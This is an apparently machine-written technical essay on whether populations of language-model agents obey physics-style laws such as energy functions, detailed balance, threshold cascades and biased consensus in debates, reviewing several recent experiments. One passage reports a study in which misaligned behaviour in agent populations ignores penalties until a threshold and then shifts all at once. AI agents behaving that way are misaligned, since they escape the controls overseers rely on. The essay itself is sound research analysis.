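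For agents that follow the choice rule, the condition is simple. Let Jᵢⱼ be the pull of agent j on agent i, and let βᵢ be agent i's inverse noise. Around a four-move loop, the logarithm of the ratio of the two products is ±4(βᵢJᵢⱼ − βⱼJⱼᵢ), so the group has an energy function only if

βᵢJᵢⱼ = βⱼJⱼᵢ for every pair

Blume and Durlauf give the same condition in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*. The agents' leanings do not appear in it because each agent switches once in each direction, which cancels its leaning. Agents can therefore have very different leanings and still share an energy function, but any two agents must pull on each other equally strongly.

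One can write down the Ising energy even when two agents pull on each other unequally. But Weiderpass, Sharma and Sethi (2024) point out in *Solving the Kinetic Ising Model with Non-Reciprocity* that this energy contains only the sum Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ, so any difference between the two pulls disappears. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. For the pair with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, the Ising energy predicts agreement 82 per cent of the time, close to the true 80. When B ignores A, it predicts 75 per cent instead of 70. For matching pennies the two pulls cancel, and the formula describes two agents who choose independently at random.

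### Networks, lists and memory

Influence can be unequal even if the developer treats every agent alike. Blume and Durlauf give an example with three agents on a line, each trying to match the average of its neighbours. The middle agent has two neighbours, so each end agent influences it with strength J/2, while it influences each of them with strength J. An energy function exists only if J = 0. Under this averaging rule, an energy function requires every agent to have the same number of neighbours. If agents respond to the sum of their neighbours' choices instead, an energy function exists on any network. El and colleagues fitted a rule that uses sums, but agents that respond to averages would have no energy function on the same irregular networks.

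The shape of the agents' response curve affects whether they have an energy function on a network, but not in a group where every agent sees all the others. Suppose the agents in such a group are identical and respond only to the number of others on yes. If two of them switch to yes in turn, the first sees k others on yes and the second sees k + 1, whichever agent goes first. Both orders give the same ratio of probabilities, so the group passes the test whatever curve the agents follow. The identical agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied pass it even where the tanh curve fits badly, provided they respond only to the count.

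On a grid, two neighbours see different sets of agents, so the order matters unless each additional "yes" an agent sees multiplies its odds of answering yes by the same factor. The tanh rule meets this condition, but a rule such as "follow the local majority, but make a mistake 10 per cent of the time" does not. Blume and Durlauf note that no energy function exists for rules with a fixed mistake rate when interaction is local.

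The logistic rule that De Nobili fitted to agents on a grid uses the sum of the four neighbours' states, so the fit cannot show whether all four count equally. For example, if the program always lists the neighbour above first and the model gives the first item more weight, each agent influences the one below it more than that agent influences it. De Nobili acknowledges that agents may respond to the order of the list and leaves a direct test for future work. A researcher could do this test with the recorded updates by fitting a separate weight for each position, then checking whether the weights for above and below are equal and whether those for left and right are equal.

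De Nobili reports indirect evidence against an energy function. Grids with an odd number of agents per side gave different exponents from grids with an even number, most clearly for Llama. If the group had an energy function, the peak in the fluctuations should not depend on whether the side is odd or even, so De Nobili attributes the difference to persistent flows around loops of arrangements. This evidence is weak because the exponents come from a few grid sizes, with as few as six runs per setting.

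Memory causes a more obvious failure. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, an agent remembers its last five meetings. After five matches on A and then a meeting on B, it forgets the oldest match and cannot return to its previous memory in one step. The reverse move has zero probability, so the agents' memories cannot have an exact energy function. An approximate energy function for the shares of each word may still work, as Minegishi and colleagues found in groups of unequal models.

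### Potential games

Game theorists have found a large class of groups that have an energy function. In a potential game, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996, a single function Φ changes by the amount a player gains or loses whenever that player switches strategy. If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain, Φ rises with every switch. If the number of possible strategy combinations is finite, Φ cannot rise forever, so the players must reach a Nash equilibrium.

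Noise turns Φ into an energy function. Suppose a player who gets the chance to revise chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), given what the others are doing. The odds of a switch against its reversal are exp(β × gain), and in a potential game the gain is the change in Φ. Detailed balance therefore holds, and in the long run the group visits arrangement a with probability

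π(a) = exp(βΦ(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βΦ) over all arrangements. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution, and Φ is simply −E. Lawrence Blume brought this approach to games in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), which studies players on a lattice who respond to their neighbours.

The result covers many ordinary situations. *Graphical Potential Games* (2015) lists coordination games and congestion games among the examples. In a congestion game, such as drivers choosing between roads, an option gets worse as more players choose it. The paper also shows that if certain rules of play converge, the players are in a potential game.

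Potential games answer part of the game theorists' objection to spin models, because the agents have goals and the game still has an energy function. But the players in Blume's result respond only to what the others are doing now, and do not consider how the others will react. The language-model sellers that avoided undercutting because it could start a price war did consider this, so a potential for the single-period game would not predict their prices.

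### The stag hunt

The arrangement with the lowest energy is not always the best one for the agents. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

The potential Φ is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare, and 0 when they differ. When one hunter switches, Φ changes by the same amount as that hunter's payoff. If one hunter leaves a joint stag hunt to hunt hare, that hunter loses 1, and Φ falls from 1 to 0. If the other hunter then switches to hare too, that hunter gains 3, and Φ rises from 0 to 3. At β = 1 the weights are as follows.

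| Arrangement | Φ | exp(Φ) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Both hare | 3 | 20.1 | 81% |
| One of each (two arrangements) | 0 | 2.0 | 8% |

The pair spends 81 per cent of its time hunting hare, although both agents would get a higher payoff from hunting stag together. The potential measures how much a hunter loses by switching alone, which is 3 when both hunt hare and 1 when both hunt stag. Making the agents more reliable, by raising β to 2, increases the share of time spent hunting hare to 98 per cent.

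As a spin model, this game has a coupling of J = 1 and a field of 0.5 towards hare. The field comes from the risk of hunting stag alone, not from a preference for hare or a bias in training, so a developer can change it by changing the payoffs. If the payoff for hare were 1 instead of 3, the field would be 0.5 towards stag.

Large groups can also take too long to reach the Gibbs distribution for it to be useful. Suppose each of many agents earns its average payoff against the rest of the group. By the formula for h_c given earlier, a group that starts on stag stays there if β is above about 3.6, even though hare has lower energy. Blume and Durlauf distinguish two time scales. Over any fixed stretch of time, a large group follows the rate equation and stays near the consensus where it started. It favours the highest potential only in the very long run.

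### When all agents update at once

Blume's result requires agents to revise one at a time, but in many debates between language models, all agents answer at once in each round. Suppose two agents copy each other with probability 0.9. If they take turns, they agree 90 per cent of the time. If they update together, a split pair swaps sides with probability 0.81, from (yes, no) to (no, yes), and will probably swap back in the next round. A pair that agrees keeps its opinion with the same probability. In the long run, the two agents agree only half of the time, although the couplings are the same and still symmetric.

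The pair swaps because each agent responds to the other's previous choice. If s is the old arrangement and s′ the new one, and there are no fields, the rule favours pairs of arrangements with a low value of

E(s, s′) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ s′ᵢ sⱼ

This function compares new choices with old ones. With J = 1, it equals −2 both for two agents who disagree and then swap choices and for two who agree and stay put, so the rule gives both moves the same weight. With symmetric couplings, exchanging s and s′ leaves the function unchanged, so the group still passes Kolmogorov's test, but its energy function is no longer Ising's. Without noise, the group ends up either in a fixed arrangement or in a cycle of two steps.

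The effect is larger when agents try to differ from the majority, as customers do in the El Farol bar problem. In a large group where every agent sees the average opinion m and J is negative, with β|J| = 1.5, opinions settle at an even split if agents update one at a time. If they all update at once, m alternates between 0.86 and −0.86 from round to round.

A developer can prevent much of this by having agents answer in random order, or by reminding each agent of its own last answer. If two agents disagree and each is influenced as strongly by its own last answer as by its partner's, each is equally likely to choose either answer, so they no longer swap every time. El and colleagues left earlier votes out of the prompt, so their agents did not have this reminder.

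### A loop test on single agents

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies Kolmogorov's test to language models. Its states are the successive outputs of one agent, not the arrangements of a group. In the simpler task, each state is a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. The agent sees one such word, such as WIZARDS, and has to produce another, such as BUZZY. The probability of a transition is the share of attempts in which the first word led to the second.

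GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in about 20,000 attempts. In 140 sets of three words, transitions occurred in both directions between each pair. For each of these triplets, the product of the transition probabilities was the same in both directions around the loop, within sampling error. The same was true of 620 triplets from a more complicated agent, which used ten language models to propose formulas that fit a set of measurements.

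Song and colleagues also fitted a potential V, which gives each word or formula a number, and compared differences in V with the logarithms of the transition ratios. The correlation was 0.92 for formulas and 0.77 for words. Data simulated to obey detailed balance gave 0.97 and 0.90, while data with randomly redrawn transitions gave 0.00 and 0.15. Detailed balance therefore holds only approximately in these tasks. It failed when the states were strings of random integers, where the correlation was about 0.4.

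The triplets are a lenient test because they include only transitions observed in both directions. A strong one-way cycle would produce few or no reverse transitions and so drop out of the sample. For the formulas, 1,317 pairs had more than one transition each way, while 18,935 had transitions in only one direction. Song and colleagues report that most of the one-way pairs are also compatible with V, but most of those pairs rest on a single observed transition. The test could not be applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model nearly always answered ATTITUDE. All its two-way transitions involved that word, so there was no loop to check.

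None of this shows that a population has an energy function. The ten models in the formula task supplied steps in a search, and the researchers did not measure how one agent's choice changed another's. Even if every agent satisfied detailed balance perfectly, the population might not. In matching pennies, if B's choice is fixed, A has only two states, and moving between them forms no loop, so A satisfies detailed balance. The same is true of B when A's choice is fixed, but the two agents do not satisfy it when they respond to each other.

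Song and colleagues come closest to modeling a group when they calculate the effect of voting. In their calculation, an agent generates several candidates and moves to a new state only if at least n of them agree. For transitions that are individually rare, this raises every transition ratio to the power n and so multiplies V by n. Voting among independent copies therefore acts like a reduction in noise.

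### Predictions without an energy function

A group without an energy function still has rules for its moves, and researchers can calculate with those directly. Suppose one large group of agents follows its own majority and that of a second group, while the second follows its own majority and opposes the first. With β absorbed into the couplings, the two averages change according to

dm_A/dt = tanh(Jm_A + Km_B) − m_A

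dm_B/dt = tanh(Jm_B − Km_A) − m_B

where J is the pull within a group and K the pull between groups. If J is below 1, both groups spiral towards an even split. If J = 1.2 and K = 0.5, the even split is unstable and there is no other resting point, so the groups chase each other indefinitely. One cycle takes roughly 15 choices per agent. No energy function could predict this.

*Dynamical phase transitions in the nonreciprocal Ising model* (2024) studies a version of this model on a lattice, in which each spin tends to lower its own "selfish energy". How the agents are connected also affects their collective behaviour. *Local pair correlations and network geometry govern collective oscillations* (2026) simulates such spins on networks where every node has four neighbours, and rewires the links without changing that number. Simulation requires only the probability of each move, so it works whether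 or not the loops balance. However, each run covers only one set of parameters, whereas a formula covers them all.

According to Fruchart and Vitelli, unequal influence can make a small disturbance grow before it dies away, even in a stable system, which makes the system more sensitive to noise. Weiderpass and colleagues solved a chain of spins exactly and found that unequal influence between neighbours makes correlations drift along the chain. Galla and Farmer found that when players in a game keep learning from each other, their strategies can change chaotically.

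*Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment on one-way influence between language models. The researchers ran two copies of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, for 200 rounds at the same sampling temperature. In some runs, one copy read the other's messages but sent none back. The researchers' code classified each output as failed, "D" or other. At the lowest temperature, D made up about 4 per cent of an isolated copy's outputs but about 25 per cent of the listener's, although the sender almost never produced it. When the researchers reversed the direction of the messages, the other copy changed instead. A recording of a third copy had as much effect as a live sender.

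Li and colleagues explain this with a rate model in which an output passes from failed to other to D and back, and incoming messages speed up the forward steps. If λ and μ are the two forward probabilities and c and d the corresponding reverse ones, the long-run share of D is

(μ/d) / (1 + c/λ + μ/d)

Stronger messages raise λ and μ, which reduces failures and increases D, as observed. With constant messages, these three states form a line with no loops, so the listener alone would have an energy function. The sender and listener together have none, because the listener responds to the sender but the sender doesn't respond to the listener. Message order also mattered. In one example, reversing the same five messages changed the answers, so a model that only counts messages would miss part of the effect.

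Rate equations can also describe groups that a selection process keeps out of equilibrium. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026), a language model proposes edits and a gate accepts or rejects them. Without the gate, the population drifts towards whatever the language model already favours. With the gate, it settles into a steady state in which edits continue to flow. Leaving a plateau then requires changing a parameter such as the temperature or the strictness of the gate.

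A rate equation that doesn't assume an energy function can still have the wrong response curve. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested the common assumption that misaligned behaviour in a population changes smoothly with rewards and controls. None of the language-model populations in the study behaved this way. A researcher who assumes a smooth curve could therefore predict a gradual response to a new penalty when the agents actually ignore the penalty until it reaches some level and then all change at once.

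## What differences between agents do to the predicted transition

Most of the formulas so far give every agent the same response curve, but real groups often mix models, roles and sources of information. Replacing the members with one average agent can fail badly, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in the 1970s using an imaginary riot.

### One missing person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. The person with threshold 0 still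 breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there.

This sensitivity also makes similar crowds behave differently. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although all of them are drawn from the same population.

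In another example, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot when the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above that value. A wider spread helps this crowd act together because it adds people who will riot even if no one else does.

People in Granovetter's model never make mistakes, but language models usually answer with some randomness. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of rioters approaches each person's threshold. At their lower noise level, a single rioter in the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1 leads to an average of about four rioters in the next round, so the missing person no longer stops the riot. They found that a little randomness in individuals makes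 the group's outcome more predictable, especially in large groups.

### A spread of leanings

Thresholds are leanings in a different notation. Without noise, an agent chooses yes when Jm + h is positive, so it joins once the share of yes exceeds

½(1 − h/J)

An agent with no leaning (h = 0) has a threshold of one half, and an agent with h = J has a threshold of zero, so it acts even if no one else does. Granovetter's crowd is therefore a random-field model with a different h for each person and no noise.

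To find the transition in such a model, let ρ(h) be the density of leanings, meaning the share of agents per unit of h. At average opinion m, the agents on yes are those with h above −Jm. If m rises by a small amount ε, this cutoff moves down by Jε and a share Jρε of the agents switches from no to yes. Each switch changes an agent's state by 2, so the group's response rises by 2Jρε. The even split is unstable if the response exceeds the original change, which means

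2Jρ(0) > 1

For a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero with standard deviation σ, ρ(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), and the condition becomes

σ < √(2/π) J ≈ 0.8 J

*Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling* gives the same limit, 0.798 J.

The slope also explains why Granovetter's first crowd is so fragile. Evenly spread thresholds correspond to leanings spread evenly between −J and J, with a density of 1/(2J), so the slope is exactly 1 at every stage of the riot. Each new rioter brings in one more on average, so any gap can stop the chain.

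Suppose something pushes every agent towards yes by the same amount, H, and H gradually increases. With J = 1 and σ = 0.5, a group that starts on no mostly stays there until H reaches about 0.18, when 17 per cent of the agents have switched. A tiny further increase in H takes the share on yes to 99 per cent. With σ = 1, the share on yes rises smoothly and is about 75 per cent at H = 0.18.

Noise lowers the limit on σ, because the slope at an even split becomes βJ times the average of 1 − tanh²(βh). At β = 1.5 the limit is about 0.56 J. Identical agents with this β would be well into the ordered region, but a moderate spread of leanings would keep the group evenly split.

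The average and standard deviation are still not enough to predict the outcome, which depends on the whole distribution, as it does for the rioters. Suppose half of the agents have h = 0.5 and half have h = −0.5, with J = 1 and no noise. The standard deviation σ is 0.5, well below the limit for a bell curve, yet the even split is stable because no agent is close to switching. Full agreement is also stable.

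The transition also depends on the network connecting the agents. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) reports that on a square grid, the group jumps only if σ is below about 0.64 J, where J is the pull of one neighbour. Treating each agent's four neighbours as a sample of the whole group would put the limit at 3.2 J, five times too high. *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* reports that on branching, tree-like networks, a jump requires at least four neighbours per agent.

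### Sudden changes in society

Bouchaud, a physicist who works in finance, uses the random-field model to explain why societies sometimes change abruptly when their circumstances change slowly. In one example, people decide whether to trust the financial system. Its soundness gradually declines, but most people keep trusting it because others do. The most cautious leave first, their exit persuades a few more, and each departure leads to 2Jρ others on average. When this number reaches 1, a small piece of bad news can empty the banks. Trust returns only once conditions are much better than they were when it collapsed.

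Researchers can also test the model without measuring anyone's leaning. As a behaviour spreads, its rate of change rises to a peak and then falls. If people decide independently, a peak half as wide should be twice as high. Close to the critical point of the random-field model, it should be only 2^(2/3) (about 1.6) times as high.

Bouchaud and a co-author compared European countries and found exponents of 0.71 ± 0.11 for falling birth rates and 0.62 ± 0.07 for the adoption of mobile phones. For 17 rounds of applause dying out after concerts, the exponent was 0.64 ± 0.07. All three are close to the predicted two thirds and below 1, the value expected if people chose independently. The comparison between countries assumes that the outside incentive changed equally fast in each, and it may mislead if the total change differed. Applause is the most convincing case because it comes closest to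 a controlled experiment.

### Average the curves, not the agents

Many economic models use a version of the average agent, replacing all consumers with one "representative" consumer whose choices equal everyone's combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this substitution is unjustified even if every real consumer behaves exactly as economic theory assumes.

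One objection to using a single representative for a group is that a new rule often affects some people and not others, so a representative who matched the group before the change may not match it afterwards. Kirman's example is a rule on how much investors may borrow to buy shares, which binds only some of them. Another objection is that the representative can prefer situation A to B while every person it stands for prefers B to A. An economist therefore cannot work out what would benefit a group's members just by matching the group's choices.

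The two camps with leanings of 0.5 and −0.5 show how the same mistake could arise with AI agents. Their average leaning is zero, and a group of noiseless agents with no leaning would reach consensus from almost any start, because each agent would join even the smallest majority. But the group with two camps stays split unless one side begins with more than 75 per cent of the agents.

When every agent sees the whole group, the correct procedure is to average the response curves:

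m = average over all agents of tanh(βᵢ(Jᵢm + hᵢ))

Suppose no agent leans toward either opinion, and half of the agents have βJ = 0.2 while the other half have βJ = 2.2. The model predicts the transition at the same point as for identical agents with the average βJ of 1.2, because the slope of the averaged response curve at an even split is the average of βJ. But the mixed group settles at m = 0.38, while the identical agents settle at m = 0.66.

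A curve measured for the whole group also cannot distinguish noisy agents from agents that differ from one another, because identical agents that choose at random can produce the same S-shape as consistent agents with different leanings. Bouchaud points out that the two kinds of group behave differently once their agents interact. In a small group, for example, noisy agents can overturn the majority by chance, while agents with fixed leanings and no noise keep their current choices. Asking each agent the same question several times would distinguish the two cases.

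### Biased consensus in debates

Okawa applied averaged curves to debates between language models. An agent's pull towards one option has three parts: conformity to the answers it sees, a preference for the better answer, and a bias. For two options and identical agents, the average opinion in the next round is

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λzm(t) + h ± γ/2) / T] + noise

Here λ is the agent's conformity, z is the number of other answers it sees, h is its preference for the better answer, γ is the strength of the bias and T is the sampling temperature. The plus or minus sign gives the direction of the bias. The random term shrinks roughly as 1/√z. The theory predicts a biased consensus when λz/T exceeds about 1.

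Two experiments used realistic tasks. In the first, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each planned how to invest $10,000 and revised their plans over seven rounds after reading the others'. Bias meant the share of the money placed in American assets. In the second, panels of six agents, all running on GPT-3.5 or all on GPT-4, judged 148 pairs of answers written by those two models. Here, bias meant a panel's tendency to prefer its own model's answers.

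In Okawa's study, groups of agents reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.1. At 0.8 and 1.4, their initial bias affected them less. The groups also performed worse at low temperatures, although Okawa measured investment returns over only five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026.

In a more controlled experiment, groups of eleven agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a task. Neither question had a correct answer. Okawa could add a bias of any size by making one option's word more likely. At low temperatures even a weak bias led to near-unanimity, but at higher temperatures it did not. The change was a gradual crossover, as the theory predicts for eleven agents.

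Lower temperatures would produce some of this agreement even if the agents ignored each other. With λ = 0 and a total leaning of 0.2, the formula gives m = 0.96 at T = 0.1 and 0.14 at T = 1.4. Fitting the formula to the Jane and John debates gave negative conformity for the GPT models, which means they tended to move away from the majority. The rapid growth of bias after the first round in the realistic tasks is better evidence that the agents influence each other than the effect of temperature.

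### Do mixed groups resist bias?

Okawa's theory predicts that mixing agents smooths the transition, because an average of several S-curves with different positions and slopes is flatter than a single steep one. Okawa tested this with groups of three drawn from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 at a sampling temperature of 1.2. As the added bias varied, the final average opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups with one model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

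Some narrowing is unavoidable when models lean in different directions, since an average cannot be more extreme than its most extreme member. More impressively, Okawa measured each model's parameters in groups containing only that model, then used them to predict the mixed groups fairly accurately. This supports averaging the models' curves, though only for groups of three in which every agent saw all the answers.

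For the realistic tasks, Okawa mixed sampling temperatures instead of models. The investing groups had two agents at each of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the judging panels had two at each of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The table compares these mixed groups with groups in which every agent used 1.5, and gives standard errors.

| Measure | All at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investing: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
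| Investing: return relative to the market | 1.522 ± 0.106 | 1.607 ± 0.116 |
| Judging: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging: performance | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four differences favour the mixed groups, but none is large enough to rule out chance. The largest, for bias in investing, is about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming the runs were independent. The theory also predicts little effect from such similar temperatures. The slope of the averaged curve at an even split depends on the average of 1/T, which is 0.669 for the investing mix and 0.667 for a uniform temperature of 1.5, so the mix's curve is only very slightly steeper there.

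Okawa's other remedies act more directly on λz/T. Developers can raise the sampling temperature, show each agent fewer of the others' answers, or discourage conformity in the prompt. The controlled experiments support showing fewer answers. Mixing models is most likely to help when their biases point in different directions, and it does little against a bias they all learned from similar training data.

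### The Flag Game

Agents running on the same model can also differ in what they know. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied this with a hidden flag, chosen from 28 national flags made up of stripes and triangles. Each agent sees a rectangle covering one sixteenth of the flag. Some rectangles identify the country, but others fit several. For instance, a piece with only red and white could come from the flag of France or Peru.

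In the main version, a program repeatedly picks one agent to speak and another to listen. The speaker names a country and gives a reason in one sentence. The listener always sees its own piece of the flag and remembers the last eight messages it heard. Groups of GPT-4o agents were most accurate with 16 members, where accuracy is the average share of agents naming the right country at the end.

Pavlova and Tanaka counted a run as a consensus if at least 85 per cent of the agents named the same country, and as polarised if at least two countries had at least 25 per cent each. In the remaining runs, opinions ended up more scattered. The table shows how the percentages vary when these cutoffs change.

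| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

When groups fail to settle on the right country, small ones often agree on a wrong one, while large ones split between the right country and a plausible rival. With about 40 runs per group size, this shift from wrong consensus to polarisation is clear, but the decline in correct consensus from 16 agents to 128 could be due to chance.

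### Why larger groups split

The theory reduces the game to the true country and one rival. An agent's piece of the flag favours the true country with probability a_T, favours the rival with probability a_R, and is otherwise ambiguous. Agents with clear evidence never change their minds, while those with ambiguous evidence copy the speakers they hear and may accept one country more readily than the other.

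If each agent independently has evidence for the truth with probability a_T and evidence for the rival with probability a_R, the chance that nobody in a group of N has evidence for the truth is (1 − a_T)^N, and the chance that nobody has evidence for the rival is (1 − a_R)^N. Granovetter's calculation of the chance that a crowd has no instigator takes the same form. One of Pavlova and Tanaka's examples implies a_T ≈ 0.29 and a_R ≈ 0.16. With these values, a group of 4 has a 25 per cent chance of lacking evidence for the truth and a 50 per cent chance of lacking evidence for the rival. In a group of 16, these chances fall to 0.4 per cent and 6 per cent.

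Small groups therefore often lack the evidence they need, and the ambiguous agents can all drift to the wrong answer. In a somewhat larger group, someone usually knows the truth, and there may still be nobody to defend the rival. A very large group almost always contains defenders of both, and neither side can convert the other. If ambiguous agents accept both countries equally readily, the long-run share naming the true country averages

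z_T / (z_T + z_R)

where z_T and z_R are the numbers of agents with clear evidence for the truth and the rival. In the example this is 65 per cent in a large group. With the slight preference for the truth that Pavlova and Tanaka assume, it is 72 per cent, and the remaining 28 per cent makes the group polarised.

The theory explains the split better than the peak in accuracy. With fixed evidence probabilities, it predicts no peak. Pavlova and Tanaka obtain one, at 32 agents instead of 16, only by averaging over the different shares of rival evidence measured in the runs. They also chose values for the preference for the truth and the total share of clear evidence that made the theory's predictions resemble the results. Whether agents with clear evidence hold firm, as the theory assumes, also depends on the language model. GPT-4o held firm when its memory contained only messages naming another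 country, but Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly abandoned what it had seen.

### Position and role

In the same game, the effect of a piece of evidence can depend heavily on which agent holds it. Pavlova and Tanaka started with a group of eight agents, only 25 per cent of whom ended up naming Germany, the right answer. They then replayed the game with the same order of speakers and listeners, each time giving one agent a piece that clearly identified the German flag. Three agents had started with identical uninformative pieces. Giving the clear piece to one of them raised the final share by 75 percentage points, to 100 per cent, while giving it to the other two raised it by 50 and 13 points. Each figure comes from a single game, but the group's composition was the same in all three, so no average of its members' evidence could have predicted the difference.

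Pavlova and Tanaka gave each agent a score in advance, multiplying the improvement in its own accuracy by how early its messages could reach the others, directly or through intermediaries. The agent with the highest score was the most influential. The other scores were less reliable. For example, one agent with the third-highest score improved the result by only 13 points.

An agent's role can matter as much as its position. In another version, eight agents report to a manager that gives the final answer without ever seeing the flag. Teams with a GPT-5.4 manager were right 57 per cent of the time, while teams with the same observers and a GPT-4o manager were right about 48 per cent of the time. When agents spoke in pairs, groups running entirely on GPT-4o did better than groups running on GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 groups did better when everyone saw all the reports. A developer therefore cannot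 assign each model one number for quality or influence and reuse it after changing the agents' roles.

### Which differences average out

A researcher can average over known differences in agents' leanings, models or private evidence if the group is large, every agent sees the whole group, and the differences are unrelated to the agents' positions. The researcher measures each type's response curve, weights it by the type's share of the group, and solves one equation. Interacting groups can still jump or depend on their starting point, but the averaged curve predicts this too.

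Small groups don't meet the first condition. If leanings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average leaning of ten agents drawn at random typically differs from the population's by 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. In the earlier example with the same spread, a common push of 0.18 moved a large group from 17 to 99 per cent on yes. The choice of members can therefore decide what a panel of ten concludes, whereas for a thousand agents the typical difference is only 0.016. For a small panel, a developer needs to simulate the actual members or many randomly drawn panels.

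Unequal connections between agents can change the predicted transition. Granovetter considered a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If the person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. In simulations, adding friendships to a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually cut the riot from 100 people to one. A hub, which is an agent that many others read, has a similar but larger effect, as do a few committed agents in the best-connected positions.

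Coordination can shift m sharply even without a network. If a thousand agents choose independently by tossing coins, m typically differs from zero by about 0.03. If a shared instruction makes 100 of them switch from no to yes at once, m changes by 0.2. Measuring the agents one at a time would not reveal this risk, because each can have the same response curve as an independent agent until the instruction arrives.

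## Do laws fitted in experiments hold for deployed populations?

Every number in the preceding sections, from the majority force to the critical mass, describes agents under the conditions of one experiment. The researchers usually wrote the prompts, chose the model, offered two options, limited the agents' memory and decided who heard whom. Deployed agents have owners who write their own prompts and switch models. The agents can also use tools, write freely, choose their contacts and interact with people. Some of these differences change only the value of a parameter, so measuring it again is enough, but others change the form of the equation.

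### New prompts and new models

A fitted coupling J depends on both the model and the prompt. In Itkin's experiment, for example, adding a tally of opinions to the prompt was enough to stop GPT-4o's β from falling in large groups. But that experiment changed every agent's prompt at once. When thousands of owners write different prompts, the population has an unknown spread of response curves, and the transition depends on that spread.

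Changing the model can matter just as much. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight language models identical instructions to maximise their group's revenue, in a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. A forecast for o3 agents based on o3-mini's result would have predicted about three times the actual result, and adjusting upward for o3's greater ability would have increased the error. Prompts with explicit protocols also roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the competence to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped models that withheld information.

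### Free choices on a public wiki

The best field test of a physics-style model comes from a small public wiki. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents taking timed tests began leaving notes there for one another, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. The wiki's records contain each edit, along with the page and the list of recent edits as they appeared at the time, so researchers can compare an agent's choice with the options it could see.

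These agents had far more than two options, since they could write on any of hundreds of pages or create a new one. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* describes where they wrote with a very simple rule: an agent chose a page with a probability close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. In the paper's simulation, agents create a page 26 per cent of the time, the observed rate, and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random and write on the same page. At least 20 agents met on 2.8 per cent of the simulated pages and 3.1 per cent of the real ones, although nobody had adjusted the simulation to match these figures.

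A similar model of usernames is less well tested. Its agents build names from pieces of recent names and invent a new piece 7 per cent of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the records, but the researchers chose the 7 per cent rate partly to match the recorded number.

The clearest comparison with the laboratory involves wording. The researchers studied 17 conventions with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, an agent writes A with probability

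P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A and μ_B are the chances that it writes A or B out of habit, whatever is on the page. With m = 2ρ − 1, the average of an agent's next choice is

(1 − μ_A − μ_B)m + (μ_A − μ_B)

This is a straight line with a slope below 1, so there is no phase transition. For terms coined on the wiki, μ_A and μ_B add up to 0.09 on average. If the two are equal and a page is split 60 to 40, the next agent writes the majority form 59 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo in the opinion experiments.

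The steep S-curve found in the laboratory did not appear on the wiki. This may be because the wiki's agents ran on different models and were wording notes, not choosing an opinion to support. Agents that copy the first example they read would also copy each wording in proportion to its share, but the records do not show what each agent read. Proportional copying gives majorities no extra advantage, so early chance events matter more, as in Tanaka's model of drift.

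### Memory longer than a few messages

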